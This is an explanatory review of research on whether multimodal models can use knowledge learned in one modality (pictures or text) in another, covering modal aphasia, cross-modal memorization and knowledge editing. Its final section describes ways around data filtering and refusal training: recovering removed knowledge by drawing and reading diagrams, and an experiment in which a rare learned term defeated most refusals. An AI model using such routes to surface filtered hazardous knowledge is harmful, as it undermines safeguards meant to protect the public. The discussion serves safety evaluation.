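A model can retain something useful from pictures without being able to use it in an answer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, provides evidence of this using simple rendered scenes of coloured objects. The researchers trained a unified model to generate such scenes from text, describe them and answer questions about them. They removed one concept, such as "yellow", from either the generation data or the descriptions and questions, and tested whether the model could still use it in the task it was missing from.

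Colours and shapes did not transfer between drawing and answering questions in either direction. A model that had learned to draw yellow objects, but had never been trained on captions or questions about yellow, did no better on questions about yellow than a model that had never encountered the colour. Sizes, counts and spatial relations partly transferred from answering questions to drawing. Of these, only counts transferred from drawing to answering questions, and only slightly.

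The researchers then trained the models on the missing colours and shapes for another 2,000 steps. Models that had already learned to draw a concept learned to answer questions about it faster, and their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than that of models that had not. Learning to draw a concept therefore helped the models answer questions about it, but only after more training had connected the two skills.

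This model processes image tokens and text tokens in separate feed-forward layers, and BAGEL also has separate branches for understanding and generating images. A fact learned on the image side may therefore be stored in weights that the model never uses when answering a text question. This separation is a plausible cause of the failures, but it cannot be the only one.

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, found a similar failure in two unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained only the language model at the core of each, leaving the parts that encode and decode images unchanged. The models learned to generate portraits of 600 invented people from their names, covering every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options. Given a name, the models drew these attributes about three times as accurately as they stated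 them, even though the questions were multiple-choice. Their text answers were barely better than guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time.

Aerni and colleagues also taught the models made-up words for colours, shapes, positions and background patterns. The models could draw combinations of these words that did not appear in training, so they had not just memorised whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures. But when asked in text which position a made-up word stood for, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

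### Film posters from memory

The same researchers looked for this failure, which they call modal aphasia, in the commercial model ChatGPT-5. In August 2025, they asked it to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The descriptions got about 45% of the details wrong, compared with 6% for the drawings. For the second Harry Potter film, the drawing correctly showed Harry with a sword, but the description gave him a wand and added four characters who are not on the poster.

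The scoring method exaggerates the number of errors in the descriptions. Whenever a drawing or a description included something that was not on the poster, its absence was added to the list of details to check. All of these added items came from descriptions. Without them, the error rates from one round of grading are 35% for descriptions and 5% for drawings. The ratio is still about seven to one, so the main result does not depend on including them.

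A more serious limitation is that OpenAI has not published how ChatGPT-5 produces images. A separate component might do the drawing, and the poster and its description would then rely on partly different knowledge. Aerni and colleagues think the model uses one representation for both, but their evidence is indirect. They also chose posters that the model could draw well, because the effect cannot appear otherwise, so the result shows that such gaps exist in a capable model but not how common they are.

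Telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it did not close the gap. This result is compatible with the benefit that Li and colleagues found, because their models generated a picture and could then process it, whereas ChatGPT-5 was only told to imagine one.

### Recognising a person from a description

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a much more positive result with Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model. (A vision-language model takes images and text as input but answers only in text.) For *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, they invented 100 people and generated pictures and written descriptions of each. They trained one copy of the model to name the people from their pictures and another to name them from their descriptions, then tested both copies on new pictures and new descriptions of the same people.

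Transfer occurred in both directions but worked better from images to text. In the runs with published figures, a model trained on pictures named 62–68% of the people from a description, and a model trained on descriptions named 35–36% from a picture. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

The rate of transfer is the accuracy in the untrained modality for a given accuracy in the trained one. It barely changed between 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, although larger models were more accurate overall. Using a greater variety of training pictures did not raise it either, nor did adding captioned photographs from COCO. Adding captioned pictures of other invented people did raise it.

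Gemma succeeded where the unified models mostly failed because its task was different. The descriptions it was given mention visible features, such as red hair or a pink shirt, and Gemma had learned to match such words with images before the experiment. It could therefore work out from a description what the person looks like and give the name it had learned for that appearance. The name "Arvenbrock" in the unified models' task, by contrast, gives no hint of the number 10.

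Broad agreement between words and pictures is enough for Gemma's task, because a model can miss most of the detail about a person and still find the right name. Wen and colleagues chose each person's attributes from about 68 million possible combinations, which is 26 bits of information, but picking out one person among 100 takes only 6.6 bits.

Another part of the study is much closer to the jersey example. Wen and colleagues gave each person a three-digit "favourite number" and trained a model to answer two questions about each picture, one asking for the person's name and one for the number. They then tested the model with different cues.

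| Cue | Requested answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Name | 100% |
| Picture | Favourite number | 100% |
| Description | Name | 62% |
| Description | Favourite number | 50% |
| Name | Favourite number | 7% |

The same model therefore recognised most people from a description, but could hardly ever recall a number from a name. It had learned to produce the names as answers, but its training had never required it to use them as cues. The change from pictures to text did not cause this failure of the storage premise, because a model trained only on written descriptions also scored just 8% when asked for the number by name.

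This cannot explain why the unified models failed on Arvenbrock's jersey, since the name was already the cue when they learned to draw it. The form of their answer changed instead, from a picture to words. Gemma always answered with a word, but the form of its cue changed. Present models seem to handle a change in the form of the cue much more easily than a change in the form of the answer.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a model retains a number it has no reason to learn. They printed each person's favourite number on the training pictures but trained the model only to give the name. Afterwards, the model predicted the name slightly better when a picture carried the correct number than when it carried someone else's. They used this difference to tell correct numbers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect test scores 1. The model had therefore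 retained some trace of the number, but nearly all their attempts to make it state the number failed.

### Facts that come from text

If models handle a change in the cue more easily than a change in the answer, the same should be true of facts they learned from text. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which the cue changes. They connected DINOv2 to a Qwen3 language model through a small adapter and trained only the adapter, using yes-or-no questions about 1,216 specific categories, such as whether a picture contains a crow. They then asked about general categories, such as birds, which had never appeared in the training questions.

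The combined model did clearly better than chance. DINOv2 had learned without text and the adapter had never been trained on the word "bird", so the knowledge that crows are birds must have come from the language model. Replacing the language model with a randomly initialised one brought performance close to chance. Gideoni and colleagues, by contrast, found failures for concepts missing from the paired data. One likely reason for the difference is that the paired data here included every specific category and left out only the general words.

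The experiment also indicates that transfer works only if pictures whose labels share a general category have similar representations in the vision model. When Xu and colleagues trained the adapter to call kayaks "crow" and hummus "cardinal", it no longer transferred the knowledge that crows and cardinals are birds. The language model therefore does not simply apply the rule that every crow is a bird. When the researchers swapped labels only among birds, so that penguins became "crow", transfer was about as good as with the correct labels.

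This supports a practical role for similar representations, but fairly modest similarity seems to be enough. In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues exchanged the labels of whole categories, for example by giving pictures of vegetables the names of vehicles. The pictures in each category still formed a group, but the groups no longer corresponded to the right words. Performance did not fall significantly. Apparently the two models need to group items in the same way, but the relationships between the groups can differ. The test covered only ten categories, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

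Models do much worse when they have to answer with a picture. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) taught unified models written profiles of invented characters, then asked them to draw pictures that depended on those profiles. Most of the models failed. They did much better when they first wrote out their reasoning, which turned the stored fact into an explicit instruction for the drawing.

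*Knowledge editing* changes a fact that a model has already learned, often by modifying selected weights. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) reports tests of such edits on 2,971 subjects. The edits succeeded in up to about 92% of tests in text, but in at most 18.5% of tests in directly generated images. Here too, recalling the edited fact in words before drawing helped, by up to 18.6 percentage points. As when it draws a jersey to read the number, the model first retrieves the fact in the form in which it learned it.

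Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* when they added or changed facts through further training. Training a model to give a new fact in text often had little effect on its pictures, and vice versa. When they changed a fact in one medium, the old version tended to persist in the other.

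Failures in drawing are somewhat harder to interpret than failures in text, because a model may know a fact but be unable to draw it. In a test by Wang and colleagues, where a model could answer each question in text or with a picture, BAGEL answered 88% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in text and 59% with a picture. Some of this difference may reflect poor drawing. Poor drawing is less likely to explain the failures with edited facts, because writing down the fact first improved the pictures without making the model better at drawing.

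### Skills are not facts

Some experiments find that training in one modality improves performance in the other, but do not test whether a particular fact learned in one can be used in the other. In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained four vision-language models on questions about everyday culture, such as which region a food comes from. Training on text questions raised accuracy on questions with pictures by 16 percentage points on average, and training with pictures raised accuracy on text questions by 4. One model's 40-point gain accounts for much of the 16-point average. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the models must have improved at this type of question in general.

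*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports another general benefit: adding text to the training data improved a model's understanding and generation of images. Its researchers see this as support for the platonic representation hypothesis and suggest that language captures a structure of the world that also helps with vision. But another of their experiments casts doubt on this explanation. Image generation improved even more when they replaced ordinary web text with "words" consisting of one letter repeated several times. Such text contains no information about the world, so at least part of the benefit must have another source.

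Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested whether training on images helps a language model with problems that would be easier to solve visually. They wrote short computer programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and asked models to count each kind of shape. The vision-language models did well when given the finished picture. When given only the program, they did no better than the language models they were built from. The program contains all the necessary information, so the models failed to use a skill rather than to recall a fact.

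Singh and colleagues also trained linear probes to match each model's representation of a program with DINOv2's representation of the picture the program draws. The probes worked about equally well for the original language models and for the versions trained on images. Both did better than a randomly initialised model, so text alone had produced some visual structure. Training on images also added practically nothing with ordinary photographs and captions from COCO.

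The researchers taught the model to form more picture-like representations of text. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce, from the program alone, the internal states that the original model had after processing the picture. The training included no questions about shapes and no correct counts, but the copy became better at counting. It also improved on drawings with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt contained worked examples, and the study covers only one artificial task.

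This success supports a strong form of the cue premise, in which the words produce nearly the same internal state as the matching picture. The kernels of two models can agree without this match. In the counting experiment, the researchers trained for the match directly, with a picture for every program.

### Removing text but keeping pictures

These results bear on whether developers can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing text about it from the training data while keeping photographs and diagrams. Even if the model's representations of images and text converge, text questions might not recover this knowledge, since even a unified model often cannot state what it has learned to draw. But someone might still recover it by having the model draw a diagram and then read it, or by training the model further on harmless examples, which might make other facts accessible.

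A user might also need only the picture. Aerni and colleagues trained a model to refuse requests for pictures of feet, which stood in for harmful content. It refused 89% of ordinary requests for these pictures, but only 24% of those that used a rare expression it had earlier learned for feet. The experiments also used arbitrary facts about invented people and things, whereas a model could combine a hazardous diagram with chemistry or engineering learned from other texts. Developers would have to test the filtered model itself, both in text and in pictures, and again after further training.
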